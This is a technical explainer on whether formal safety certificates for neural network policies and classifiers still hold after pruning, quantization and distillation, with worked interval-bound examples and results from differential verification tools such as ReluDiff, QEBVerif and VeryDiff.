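# Do formal safety certificates survive the compression, quantization and distillation of neural policies?

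## What does a safety certificate prove, and what does compression change?

A formal safety certificate for a neural network is a mathematical proof that the network satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated region. Testing checks only a finite sample of those inputs. Engineers want such proofs most for neural policies, networks that map observations to actions, such as steering commands for a car or turn advisories for an aircraft. A verifier is a program that tries to find either a proof or an input that violates the property.

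The network that runs on a device is often not the one that was verified. Onboard processors have limited memory and power, so engineers compress networks before deployment. Pruning deletes weights, quantization stores and computes numbers with fewer bits, and distillation trains a new, usually smaller network to imitate the original. Each method produces a different mathematical function from the one the proof covers. There is no simple answer to whether the proof is still useful after compression, and most of the evidence comes from small controllers and image classifiers.

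### The verification problem

Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, writes a property as a precondition P on the input x and a postcondition Q on the output f(x). The claim to prove is that f(x) satisfies Q for every x that satisfies P. A single counterexample, an x that satisfies P while f(x) violates Q, disproves the claim.

A common example comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its prototype networks take the distance, angles and speeds of two aircraft and score each possible advisory, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. In one rule, P is the condition that the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away, the aircraft's own speed is at least 1,145 feet per second and the intruder's is at most 60. Q is the condition that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below 1,500. The rule means that the network must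 not score "clear of conflict" too poorly when a slow intruder is more than ten miles away.

P and Q concern only inputs and outputs, so a compressed network may compute its scores differently and still obey the rule. But the claim is about a specific network, f. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) defines a verification task as a property, a network and a time limit. Replacing the network with an 8-bit copy therefore creates a new task, which has no answer yet. A verifier can return "holds" or "violated" (with a counterexample), or reach no verdict within the time limit. In the competition, a correct verdict earns 10 points, an "unknown" earns none, and a wrong verdict loses 150.

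### A proof by interval bounds

The simplest kind of proof pushes ranges of numbers through the network, one layer at a time. Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022), in *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks*, use a toy network whose two hidden neurons compute

h₁ = ReLU(5x₁ + 5x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(5x₁ − 5x₂),

where ReLU(z) = max(0, z): it passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into 0. The region P is x₁ between 0 and 0.1 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.4. The property Q is that the first output score, o₁, exceeds the second, o₂. For easy arithmetic, let the output layer be o₁ = 2h₁ + h₂ and o₂ = h₁ + 3h₂. The proof then runs as follows.

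1. The sum 5x₁ + 5x₂ is at least 5·0 + 5·0.3 = 1.5 and at most 5·0.1 + 5·0.4 = 2.5.
2. The difference 5x₁ − 5x₂ is at least 5·0 − 5·0.4 = −2 and at most 5·0.1 − 5·0.3 = −1.
3. After the ReLUs, h₁ lies in [1.5, 2.5] and h₂ is always 0.
4. So o₁ lies in [3, 5] and o₂ in [1.5, 2.5].

Everywhere in the region, o₁ is at least 3 and o₂ is at most 2.5, so this calculation is a complete certificate that o₁ is greater than o₂ there.

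The margin is the score of the required output minus the highest competing score. The intervals guarantee a margin of at least 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. The true minimum is 1.5, because h₂ is 0 and o₁ − o₂ therefore equals h₁, which never drops below 1.5. The interval bound is 1.0 too low because the calculation uses a small h₁ to bound o₁ and a large h₁ to bound o₂, although h₁ has only one value for any given input. Albarghouthi gives a clearer example, a network that computes x + (−x). Its output is always 0, but for x in [0, 1] interval arithmetic gives the range [−1, 1].

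A cruder proof uses a Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a network can magnify a change in its input. If no input moves by more than δ, each hidden neuron moves by at most 10δ, because its two input weights each have absolute value 5 and a ReLU never magnifies a change. The margin is h₁ − 2h₂, so it moves by at most 10δ + 20δ = 30δ. The region extends 0.05 in each direction from its centre, (0.05, 0.35), where the margin is 2. The margin is therefore at least 2 − 30·0.05 = 0.5 throughout the region, which happens to match the interval result. The factor 30 depends only on the weights, so it holds for every region, but it is loose, since the true factor within this region is 10.

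Interval verifiers are sound, meaning that whatever they prove is true, but they are incomplete because they cannot prove some true properties. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) also notes this, though its main theorem implies that intervals can still verify certain forms of robustness. An "unknown" result from an incomplete verifier is therefore not evidence that the network misbehaves. Better tools recover some of the lost precision by tracking how quantities depend on each other, or by splitting the input region and bounding each piece separately. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, combines linear bounds with a search that splits the problem into cases.

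### Why exact verification is hard

A complete verifier has to settle the property for every possible combination of ReLU states. Each ReLU is either on (it passes its input through) or off (it outputs 0). Once every ReLU's state is fixed, the network is linear, so linear programming can check the property in polynomial time. But a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations, and each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs.

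Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that the problem is NP-complete by translating 3-SAT, a classic hard problem, into it. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "a or b or not c". If true is 1 and false is 0, then "not q" is 1 − q, and one ReLU can represent a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃. The expression 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) is 0 when all three terms are false and 1 otherwise. The clauses can all be satisfied together exactly when the sum of their outputs can equal the number of clauses. A fast exact verifier could check that, and so solve 3-SAT fast, which hardly anyone believes is possible.

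The argument had gaps, partly because network inputs are real numbers and need not be 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired it and learned something about where the difficulty sits. In their version of the proof that the problem lies in NP, one guesses the on/off states of the ReLUs and leaves the input to a linear program. It follows that for networks with a bounded number of ReLUs the problem is solvable in polynomial time. On the other hand, it stays NP-hard with a single hidden layer and a single output, so shallow networks are no escape. (Strictly, the NP-complete task is deciding whether a counterexample exists. Proving that none does is its complement.)

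All of this describes the worst case. Reluplex splits a ReLU into its two cases only when it has to, and Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting about 10% of them, the rest didn't need splitting. Even so, Reluplex took 394,517 seconds, about 110 hours, to prove the rule about distant, slow intruders for 41 networks, and it timed out on four more. If the old proofs still apply after compression, nobody has to repeat that work for every compressed version.

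### The properties that certificates cover

*Local robustness* is the most studied property. In Katz and colleagues' definition, a network is δ-locally robust at an input x if it assigns the same label to every input whose coordinates each differ from x's by at most δ. For image classifiers, researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and at which the verifier proves it locally robust. Verification time depends heavily on δ. At one test point of an ACAS Xu network, Reluplex proved robustness in 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and in 14,560 seconds for δ = 0.1.

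*Open-loop rules* constrain a policy's output for a single input. For example, a rule might require an advisory to turn strongly right when an intruder is near and approaching from the left, or forbid a robot's policy from outputting "right" when there is an obstacle to the robot's right. Such rules are easy to read but limited in scope. Katz and colleagues state that further work is needed to show that following the networks' advisories avoids collisions.

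*Closed-loop safety* concerns what happens when a policy acts repeatedly, with each output changing the vehicle's state and the new state becoming the next input. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) gives the usual formulation. A verifier starts from a set of initial states and computes Rₜ, the set of states the system could occupy at time t. The system passes if the final set lies entirely inside a goal region and no Rₜ contains a state to avoid at that time. Exact sets are usually infeasible to compute, so verifiers compute larger sets that contain them. This is still sound, because if the larger set contains no states to avoid, neither does the exact one.

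Slack in the bounds accumulates from step to step. Everett compares methods on a simple linear system steered by a network with two hidden layers of five neurons. The error, which is 0 when the computed set fits the sampled states exactly, was 654,556 for a method that bounded the network first and the physics afterwards. It was 34 for a method that analysed the two together and also split the starting set into 16 pieces. Any change that compression makes to a policy's output enters the same feedback loop, so a change too small to break an open-loop rule can still matter after many steps.

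*Reward bounds under disturbed observations* come from reinforcement learning, where a policy learns to maximize reward. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) covers the case where an adversary alters what the policy observes, within fixed limits, while the environment still evolves from the true state. The certificate is an upper bound on how much reward the adversary can take away. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2025) bounds this loss by α·c·L·ε, where ε is the size of the disturbance and L is an upper bound on the policy network's Lipschitz constant, computed as a product of the norms of its weight matrices. The constant c is 1/4 for a policy that picks from a list of actions. The factor α is 2[1 + γ/(1−γ)²] times the largest possible reward per step, where γ is the discount on future reward.

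Pedley and colleagues concede that the bound can be loose, and a quick calculation shows how loose. With γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800 times the largest reward per step, but two discounted totals can never differ by more than 200 times that reward. So with c = 1/4, the certificate is informative only when L·ε is below about 0.04, which requires a very smooth policy or a very small disturbance.

### What pruning, quantization and distillation change

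Pruning removes individual weights or whole neurons from a trained network. The most common method removes the weights closest to zero. The remaining weights keep their exact values, so the pruned network is the original with some weights set to zero. But people often retrain the pruned network to recover lost accuracy, and this can change every remaining weight.

Quantization keeps a network's layers, neurons and connections but changes its arithmetic. *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) analyses a fixed-point scheme in which the device stores each weight w as the integer round(2^F · w), where F is the number of bits for the fractional part. With F = 4, a weight of 0.3 becomes round(4.8) = 5, which stands for 5/16 = 0.3125. An input of 0.7 becomes round(11.2) = 11, which stands for 0.6875. The device multiplies 5 by 11 to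 get 55, divides by 16 and drops the fraction. The result is 3, which stands for 0.1875, whereas the original network computes 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

So there are two sources of error. Converting the network rounds its weights once, and after that each neuron's weighted sum is rounded every time the network runs. A verifier that uses the rounded weights but exact arithmetic accounts for only the first. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) concludes more generally that a verifiable claim must specify the arithmetic as well as the weights, whether that is real numbers, 32-bit floating point or 8-bit integers.

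Engineers can quantize a network after training or simulate the low precision during training. According to *Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Compression Methods for Edge Devices*, quantizing after training often reduces accuracy substantially, and retraining can partly restore it. The difference matters for a certificate because rounding changes each weight by at most 1/32 when F = 4, while retraining has no such limit.

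Distillation trains a new network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of the old one, the teacher, on a set of example inputs. The student doesn't inherit the teacher's architecture or weights. It may have fewer layers or different types of layers, and its neurons need not correspond to the teacher's. Because a certificate covers a whole region of inputs, similar behaviour on the examples does not by itself show that the teacher's certificate holds for the student.

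One could try to prove that the two networks are similar. Albarghouthi states this as the property that a network f and a smaller replacement g choose the same class on every possible input, but says it is very unlikely to hold in practice. His more realistic version requires agreement only near a finite set of images. The 2026 competition introduced a new version of its specification language that lets a single property refer to several networks, so such claims can now be written in the standard format.

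### Three questions that are easy to confuse

After compression, we can ask whether the property still holds, whether the old proof still proves it, and whether the new network is easier to verify. People tend to conflate these questions, but their answers differ even in the toy network. Its hidden layer has four weights, all of magnitude 5, so a magnitude criterion provides no basis for choosing which to delete. The table shows the result of deleting each in turn.

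| Weight deleted | Range of h₁ | Range of h₂ | True smallest margin | Property holds? | Old proof still valid? | Fresh interval check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 to 2.5 | 0 | 1.5 | Yes | Yes | Proved |
| x₁ to h₁ | 1.5 to 2.0 | 0 | 1.5 | Yes | Yes | Proved |
| x₂ to h₁ | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 | No | No | Inconclusive |
| x₁ to h₂ | 1.5 to 2.5 | 0 | 1.5 | Yes | Yes | Proved |
| x₂ to h₂ | 1.5 to 2.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 1.0 | Yes | No | Inconclusive |

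Deleting the weight from x₂ to h₁ breaks the property, because at x₁ = 0 both scores are 0 and o₁ is no longer higher. If the weight from x₂ to h₂ is deleted instead, the property still holds, with a smallest margin of 1.0. The old proof is invalid, however, because it relied on h₂ being 0 and h₂ can now reach 0.5. Rerunning the interval method gives an inconclusive result, since it shows only that o₁ is at least 3 and o₂ is at most 4. A slightly better verifier, which bounds the margin h₁ − 2h₂ directly, gets 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5 and proves the property. It is common in this field for a proof to be invalid while the property is true, and an "unknown" result on the compressed network does not distinguish this case from a real failure.

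Removing the weight from x₁ to h₁ shows a different mismatch. The new ranges sit inside the old ones, so the rest of the old argument applies unchanged. The margin guaranteed by the interval proof rises from 0.5 to 1.0, but the true smallest margin is still 1.5, so the network is easier to verify but no safer.

How easy a network is to verify also depends little on its size. Albarghouthi notes that when a ReLU's input stays on one side of zero throughout the region, a verifier can replace the ReLU with a linear function and skip the case split. The ReLUs that slow verification are those whose inputs can fall on either side. Pruning may remove some case splits and introduce others. Henzinger and colleagues showed, for exact integer arithmetic, that a network that takes less memory can be harder to verify.

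## When does a certificate carry over without a new proof?

An engineer who has a proof about the original network can sometimes avoid verifying the compressed one. The engineer instead proves that, for every input in the certified region, each output of the compressed network is within τ, the output difference bound, of the same output of the original. The engineer then checks that the certified property would still hold if each of the original network's outputs changed by up to τ.

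### The margin condition

Suppose that throughout the region the original network f scores the required output, number 1, at least m higher than any competitor, number 2. In the compressed network g, the required output may score up to τ lower and the competitor up to τ higher. Therefore

g₁(x) − g₂(x) ≥ (f₁(x) − τ) − (f₂(x) + τ) ≥ m − 2τ.

If m is greater than 2τ, g makes the same decision as f everywhere in the region, and the certificate carries over. Checking the property doesn't require running a verifier on g, but τ needs its own proof.

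If the certified margin is 0.30 and τ = 0.10, the compressed network keeps a margin of at least 0.10, so the certificate transfers. With τ = 0.20, the guaranteed margin is −0.10, which neither proves nor refutes the property for the compressed network. For example, if the original's scores at some input are 0.80 and 0.50, the compressed network's could be 0.60 and 0.70, which is a violation, or 1.00 and 0.30, which is safer than before.

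A bound on a single output is easier to carry over, because only one score's change matters. The ACAS Xu rule about distant, slow intruders requires the "clear of conflict" score to stay below 1,500. If a verifier had proved that the original's score never exceeds 1,480, any compressed version with τ below 20 would also satisfy the rule. Closed-loop proofs can include similar slack. If a verifier computes the reachable sets for every steering command within τ of the original policy's, those sets also contain every path of the compressed policy, provided that the two policies' commands differ by at most τ at every state in the sets.

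The factor of 2 covers the worst case, in which the two scores move in opposite directions, but it can require much more margin than necessary when they move together. In the toy network from the previous section, deleting the weight from x₂ to h₂ raises o₁ by up to 0.5 and o₂ by up to 1.5. So τ is 1.5, and the condition would require a margin above 3, although a direct bound on the margin was enough to prove the property. Of the four possible deletions, the 2τ condition proves that the property survives only one (x₁ to h₂, which changes nothing in the region). Bounding the change in the margin directly proves that it survives three, and the fourth deletion breaks the property.

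### From the pruned network back to the original

The derivation holds regardless of which network came first, so it can also carry a proof from a pruned network back to the original. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) use it this way in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*. Ising solvers are special-purpose machines that search over binary variables and can hold only a limited number of them, so pruning helps by making the verification problem smaller.

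Their theorem concerns the smallest margin over the region. If a verifier shows that the pruned network's smallest margin lies between L and U, then

L − 2τ ≤ smallest margin of the original ≤ U + 2τ.

The original is certified robust if L is greater than 2τ, and it is provably not robust if U is −2τ or less. With τ = 0.10, a smallest margin of 0.30 in the pruned network certifies the original. A smallest margin of −0.25 means that the original's is at most −0.05, so the original fails somewhere in the region. A smallest margin above −0.20 and up to 0.20 leaves the question open. Applying the theorem to every image in a test set gives lower and upper bounds on the original's certified accuracy. Li and colleagues' experiments test their solver, not this transfer, so they don't show how often real pruned networks have a small enough τ.

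The result also holds with the original and compressed networks swapped, which is the version that matters for deployment. It transfers failures as well as proofs. If a verifier finds an input at which the original's margin is −2τ or less, the same input is a counterexample for the compressed network.

When a network is compressed more than once, the bounds on the output changes add. If pruning changes each output by at most 0.06 and quantizing the pruned network changes it by at most 0.08 more, each final output is within 0.14 of the original. The margin must exceed twice that, or 0.28, so a certificate with a margin of 0.30 still holds after both steps.

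### Why average error cannot supply τ

People who compress networks usually report test accuracy or, for distillation, the average difference between the student's outputs and the teacher's. Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) object in *ReluDiff* that such figures are only empirical evidence that a compressed network behaves well. The figures are averages over a finite sample, but τ is a maximum over every input in a region.

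Even if the error averages 0.001 over 10,000 test inputs, it can be 10 on one of them. Accuracy is even less informative, because it leaves out the scores and counts only whether the top label is right. Two networks that are each 97% accurate can disagree on 6% of the images if they make their mistakes on different ones.

The largest error in the sample is more useful than the average, but mainly for ruling a transfer out. If one tested input shows a difference of 0.16, then τ is at least 0.16, and a margin of 0.30 can't carry over by the 2τ condition. An upper bound on τ also requires a limit on how much the difference can change between tested inputs. If the difference f − g has Lipschitz constant K and every point of the region lies within r of a tested input, then τ is at most the largest measured error plus K·r. ACAS Xu networks have five inputs. With each input scaled to run from 0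 to 1, it takes 100⁵, or ten billion, test points to put every possible input within 0.005 of one. This approach is infeasible for an image with hundreds of pixels, so a usable τ has to come from the weights.

### How the difference grows from layer to layer

Consider one neuron with k inputs. The original network computes the sum of wᵢaᵢ, where the wᵢ are its weights and the aᵢ are the values arriving from the previous layer. The quantized network computes the sum of w′ᵢa′ᵢ, in which both factors may have changed. The difference splits into two parts:

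Σ w′ᵢa′ᵢ − Σ wᵢaᵢ = Σ w′ᵢ(a′ᵢ − aᵢ) + Σ (w′ᵢ − wᵢ)aᵢ.

The first part is error inherited from the previous layer, multiplied by the quantized weights. The second is new error from rounding this layer's weights. If Δ is the step between neighbouring values that a weight can take, rounding to the nearest one changes a weight by at most Δ/2. If no aᵢ is larger than A in absolute value, the second part is at most k(Δ/2)A. A ReLU never magnifies a difference, so for a whole layer

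new error ≤ (largest absolute row sum of the quantized weights) × (old error) + k(Δ/2)A.

A row holds the weights into one neuron, and its absolute row sum is the sum of their sizes with the signs dropped.

In a first layer with k = 50, A = 1 and Δ = 1/128, both networks receive the same input, so the old error is 0 and the new error is at most 50 × 1/256 × 1, or about 0.195. If these neurons were the outputs, that error alone could eliminate a certified margin of 0.39.

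Depth makes the bound much larger. Suppose that every later layer also has 50 inputs of size at most 1 and that the largest row sum is 3. The bound is then 0.195 after one layer, 0.78 after two, 2.5 after three and 7.8 after four. With six hidden layers and an output layer, the depth of an ACAS Xu network, it reaches about 213. Each extra fractional bit halves Δ and so roughly halves the bound. Getting the bound below 0.15, as a margin of 0.30 requires, would take 11 more bits per weight, which defeats the purpose of quantizing. If the row sums were below 1, errors from earlier layers would shrink as they passed through later ones, so networks with small weights are far better candidates for this kind of transfer.

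Li and colleagues give the same calculation for pruning. The new error in a layer is at most the largest absolute row sum of the deleted weights, times the largest incoming value. Deleting a weight changes it by its full size rather than by at most half a step, but without retraining, only the deleted weights add to the error. Deleting ten weights of size 0.02 from a neuron adds an error of up to 0.2, about the same as rounding all 50 weights in the example.

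A real quantized network has further sources of error, which *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) includes in its version of the recurrence. It adds the change in each neuron's bias, the constant added to the neuron's weighted sum. It also adds half a step for rounding each neuron's output, except in the last layer, which its scheme doesn't round. With steps of 1/128 for both the bias and the output, the first-layer bound rises only from 0.195 to 0.203, because each neuron has 50 weights but only one bias and one output. A device that drops the fraction, like the one in the earlier fixed-point example, can lose a whole step at each output instead of half.

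The half-step bound is valid only where no value is clipped, and a sound method must check this for each neuron. A signed 8-bit number with six fractional bits can represent values only from −2 to about 1.98, so a weight of 2.5 becomes 1.98, an error far larger than Δ/2. Hidden-layer outputs are also clipped, at just under 4 for the unsigned 8-bit numbers in this scheme.

### Bounding two networks together

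The layer formula is sound but crude, because it assumes that every rounding error pushes in the worst direction and that every incoming value is as large as possible. Using an ordinary verifier to bound each network's outputs over the actual region, then subtracting the bounds, is also a poor method. Paulsen and colleagues illustrate this with the functions 2.1x and 2x, for x between −1 and 1. Their ranges are [−2.1, 2.1] and [−2, 2], so subtracting the ranges gives a difference of up to 4.1 in either direction. The true difference is 0.1x, which never exceeds 0.1 in magnitude. The bound is 41 times too large because subtracting the ranges ignores that both functions take the same x, as interval arithmetic did with x + (−x).

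The differential verifier ReluDiff avoids this by tracking the difference between the two networks layer by layer. It pairs each neuron of one network with its counterpart in the other and computes an interval for the gap between them, using the same split into inherited and new error. It uses the actual ranges of values in the region and keeps the intervals as formulas in the inputs for as long as possible, so that opposing terms cancel. If the final interval is too wide to prove the bound, ReluDiff compares the two networks' gradients to choose which input's range to split, then repeats the analysis on the smaller regions.

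Paulsen and colleagues rounded the weights of a small example network to whole numbers. Analyzing the original and rounded networks separately bounds their output difference within [−25.76, 22.93]. Joining them into one larger network and running an existing verifier on it narrows the range only to [−21.36, 19.13], while ReluDiff gets [−0.53, 6.81] on its first pass. They also tested whether the tools could prove that a network agrees with an exact copy of itself. ReluDiff proved it in under a second. ReluVal, an interval-based verifier, ran out of time after several hours, and DeepPoly, an incomplete verifier, can't prove it however long it runs. Of 842 difference bounds for ACAS Xu, handwritten digits and human activity recognition, ReluDiff proved 745, and no other tool proved more than 413.

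Later tools tighten the bounds further. NeuroDiff, ReluDiff's successor, replaces fixed intervals with linear bounds on the difference where a ReLU might be on or off. According to *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026), this improves precision. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) presents VeryDiff, which tracks three zonotopes at once, one for each network and one for their difference. A zonotope is a set of linear expressions that share the same bounded unknowns, so it records which quantities rise and fall together. In nine comparisons with other tools on output difference bounds, VeryDiff's median speedup was more than tenfold in eight and 4.5-fold in the ninth.

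These methods work because the two networks resemble each other. When pruning removes a neuron, the verifier can replace it with a dummy that always outputs 0, so the neurons of the two networks stay paired. A distilled student with a different number of layers can't be paired with its teacher this way, and Li and colleagues leave distillation to future work.

### What QEBVerif can prove about quantized networks

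ReluDiff and NeuroDiff can handle quantized weights but not quantized neuron outputs, which can increase the error. In a network with two hidden neurons, Zhang and colleagues found a worst-case error of 0.044 when only the weights were quantized and 0.067 when the neuron outputs were quantized too. QEBVerif therefore tracks the difference between an ordinary network and one that uses fixed-point numbers throughout.

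Zhang and colleagues tested it on one ACAS Xu network, with five input points and five error limits between 0.05 and 0.4. The table shows how many of the 25 bounds each method proved without further search. The radius is measured in steps of the 8-bit input.

| Bits | Each network alone, radius 3 | Difference tracked, radius 3 | Each network alone, radius 26 | Difference tracked, radius 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
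| 4 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 24 | 0 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 5 |

At a small radius, tracking the difference gives much tighter bounds than separate analysis at 8 and 10 bits. At 10 bits, the average width of the proved output interval falls from 3.67 to 0.01. At 4 bits, separate analysis gives tighter bounds, because the rounding errors are large and the symbolic bounds magnify them in every layer. Tracking the difference also works less well as the region grows. At radius 26 and 10 bits, its average interval is 229 wide, compared with 190 for separate analysis.

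On networks that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, the advantage depends on size. At 8 bits, QEBVerif proved 136 of 150 bounds for a network with one hidden layer, against 64 for separate analysis. For a network with four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, it proved 27 against none. Accuracy gives little hint of any of this. The larger network is 97.71% accurate at 4 bits and 98.01% at 8, while the average width of the proved interval drops from 50.3 to 6.2. (These widths are upper bounds, so the real differences may be much smaller.)

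When the quick analysis fails, QEBVerif translates both networks into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. This makes the method complete, given enough time. On a larger set of ACAS Xu and MNIST tasks, with an hour allowed for each, the quick analysis alone settled 60.19%. Adding the mixed-integer program, using the difference bounds already found for the hidden neurons, raised this to 88.59%.

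Most of the tasks can therefore be solved, but a proved bound isn't always useful. The MNIST experiments used error limits from 1 to 8. Under the 2τ condition, a certificate carries over at a limit of 8 only if the image's certified margin exceeds 16. The bounds also cover only the score of the class that the original network predicts. If that score falls by at most τ but another class's score rises by more than τ, the decision can still change. The layer-by-layer analysis computes an interval for every output, so an engineer can get the missing bounds from it, but has to check them before applying the condition.

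### Proving that the decisions agree

An engineer may not care whether the scores match, as long as both networks choose the same action. Teuber and colleagues compare two formal definitions of equivalence. Under ε-equivalence, the outputs differ by less than ε at every input in the region, and this kind of claim supplies τ. Under top-1 equivalence, both networks choose the same action at every input in the region. This is the property Albarghouthi described, limited to the region, and it requires no certified margin. If it holds throughout a region where the original network provably makes the required decision, the certificate carries over.

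In the worst case, proving ε-equivalence or Top-1 equivalence is as hard as verifying a single network. Earlier work showed this for ε-equivalence, and Teuber and colleagues prove it for Top-1 equivalence. In practice, tracking the difference between the networks speeds up proofs of ε-equivalence but not of Top-1 equivalence, and Teuber and colleagues argue that no refinement of the technique will change this.

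The margin condition explains why it is much harder to prove that a compressed policy always picks the same action as the original along every path than to prove it around one input. Any region that contains a boundary between two decisions also contains inputs where the original's margin is close to zero, and there an arbitrarily small τ can flip the choice. The region a policy operates in normally contains such boundaries, because controllers usually need to switch between actions.

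They instead require agreement only where the original network is confident. Softmax, a standard formula, converts a network's scores into positive shares that add up to 1, and confidence is the largest share. If the top output has a share of at least p, every other output has at most 1 − p, so the margin between their scores is at least ln(p/(1 − p)). At 95% confidence that is ln 19, or about 2.94, so a τ below 1.47 guarantees agreement at every such input, however large the region. On this property, VeryDiff certified 327% more cases than α,β-CROWN. On pruned networks that classify particle jets for CERN's Large Hadron Collider, its median speedup was more than 300-fold.

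The guarantee excludes every input on which the original network has low confidence, which for a collision-avoidance policy may well include near-collisions. Because the guarantee ensures only that the two networks agree, the compressed network also repeats any mistake the original makes with high confidence, unless a separate certificate rules such mistakes out.

### Settling for most inputs

SimCert relaxes the requirement in another way, by requiring the two outputs to differ by at most ε on at least a fraction γ of the region's volume instead of on all of it. Li and colleagues argue that the strict version rules out an efficient network because of a single rare input, and that a failed check doesn't show whether the network deviates on 0.5% of inputs or 10%.

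The tool first computes linear upper and lower bounds on the difference, as NeuroDiff does. It then treats the input as random and applies Bernstein's inequality, which uses a random quantity's variance to limit how often it falls far from its mean. Compression errors tend to have low variance, so this gives a tighter bound than Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range. The guarantee can still be very loose. In a one-dimensional example from the paper, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the difference is within 0.5 for at least 13.9% of inputs, and Bernstein's for at least 23.6%. Working directly from the same linear bounds gives 77.8%.

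Li and colleagues also compared the probabilistic guarantee with a strict one on image classifiers with five layers of 2,048 neurons. They pruned the networks by different amounts, allowed 30 randomly chosen pixels to vary, and measured how large a variation each method could certify.

| Share pruned | Allowed difference ε | Certified radius, all inputs | Certified radius, 99.99% of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
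| 1% | 0.015 | 0.460 | 0.500 |
| 5% | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.372 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.299 | 0.350 |
| 15% | 0.12 | 0.368 | 0.439 |

Excluding one input in 10,000 from the guarantee makes the radius 9% to 20% larger. This looks like a bad tradeoff for a safety argument, because the guarantee doesn't limit how large the difference can be on the excluded inputs or where in the region they lie. An adversary who can choose the input can search for them. SimCert also assumes that the input's coordinates vary independently, but neighbouring pixels don't, and neither do the distance and angle of an approaching aircraft.

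The guarantee is weaker still for a policy because a policy acts repeatedly. A controller that acts ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions in an hour. Even if its observations followed the assumed distribution exactly, a guarantee of 99.99% would allow an average of 3.6 decisions per hour at which the difference exceeds ε. Many of those would do no harm, since a larger difference need not change the action, but a closed-loop proof can't assume that they are harmless.

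## Does a proof about the full-precision network hold for its quantized version?

A proof about the full-precision network does not reliably hold for its quantized version. The bounds in the previous section can show that a proof carries over, but they are inconclusive when too loose. Giacobbe and colleagues instead verified a full-precision network and five quantized versions of it separately, then compared the results. More than a quarter of the properties proved for the full-precision network were false for the 6-bit version, and one in 223 was false for the 10-bit version.

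### How often the verdict changes

The test network classifies handwritten digits from MNIST. Its 890 neurons comprise 784 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32, and 10 outputs. It was trained at full precision and then quantized to between 6 and 10 bits without retraining. The property checked was local robustness to a change of one grey level per pixel, or two for a third of the images. Reluplex, which treats numbers as exact reals, checked the original network, and a new verifier that reproduces integer arithmetic bit for bit checked the quantized versions. The verifiers reached a verdict on every version for 244 of the 300 test images.

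| Bits | Images robust only at full precision (share of 244) | Images robust only after quantization (share of 244) | Images robust in both | Images robust in neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 61 (25.0%) | 8 (3.3%) | 162 | 13 |
| 7 | 16 (6.6%) | 4 (1.6%) | 207 | 17 |
| 8 | 7 (2.9%) | 1 (0.4%) | 216 | 20 |
| 9 | 1 (0.4%) | 1 (0.4%) | 222 | 20 |
| 10 | 1 (0.4%) | 1 (0.4%) | 222 | 20 |

Reluplex proved the full-precision network robust on 223 of the 244 images. At 6 bits, the quantized network was not robust on 61 of those 223, so the proofs for those images did not carry over to it. At 9 and 10 bits, only one proof failed to carry over.

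The 6-bit result mostly reflects a bad classifier. Plain accuracy on the same images falls from 94.7% to 73.4%, and the robust share falls by about the same amount, from 91.4% to 69.7%. These figures suggest that an image counts as robust only if the network also labels it correctly. If so, of the 179 images that the 6-bit network labels correctly, 170 are robust and only 9 are open to attack. At least 52 of the 61 lost proofs must therefore concern images that the 6-bit network gets wrong without any attack, a problem that an ordinary accuracy test would have exposed.

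Accuracy is a much poorer warning of lost proofs at 7 and 8 bits. By the same calculation, up to 13 of the 16 proofs lost at 7 bits, and all seven lost at 8 bits, could concern images that the quantized network still labels correctly. The 10-bit network is slightly more accurate than the original (95.5%) and has the same number of robust images, but one image lost its robustness and another gained it. One of the 223 original certificates is therefore false for the 10-bit network, and an engineer who kept them couldn't tell which without verifying again.

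The table probably understates the rate of changed verdicts somewhat, because it omits the 56 images on which some verifier timed out. Huang, Wu and colleagues found in *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2023) that verification tends to be hardest near the largest radius at which a network is robust. A small rounding error also changes the verdict most easily near that radius.

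Counterexamples don't always transfer either. When both versions were vulnerable, the attack found on the original failed on the quantized network in 6% to 20% of cases, although the 20% was only about four images. Giacobbe and colleagues also attacked the quantized networks directly with a gradient-based search, which found an attack on every vulnerable image at 10 bits but missed about a tenth of them at 7 bits. So a failed attack on a low-precision network is weak evidence of robustness.

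### Why more bits do not always help

Each extra fractional bit roughly halves the bound on the rounding error, but the error itself shrinks less steadily and can change sign. Giacobbe and colleagues give the example of 5/16, or 0.3125. The last two columns below add two simple properties that the exact value satisfies.

| Fractional bits | 5/16 becomes | Above 0.3? | Below 0.35? |
|---|---|---|---|
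| 1 | 1/2 | Yes | No |
| 2 | 1/4 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 3/8 | Yes | No |
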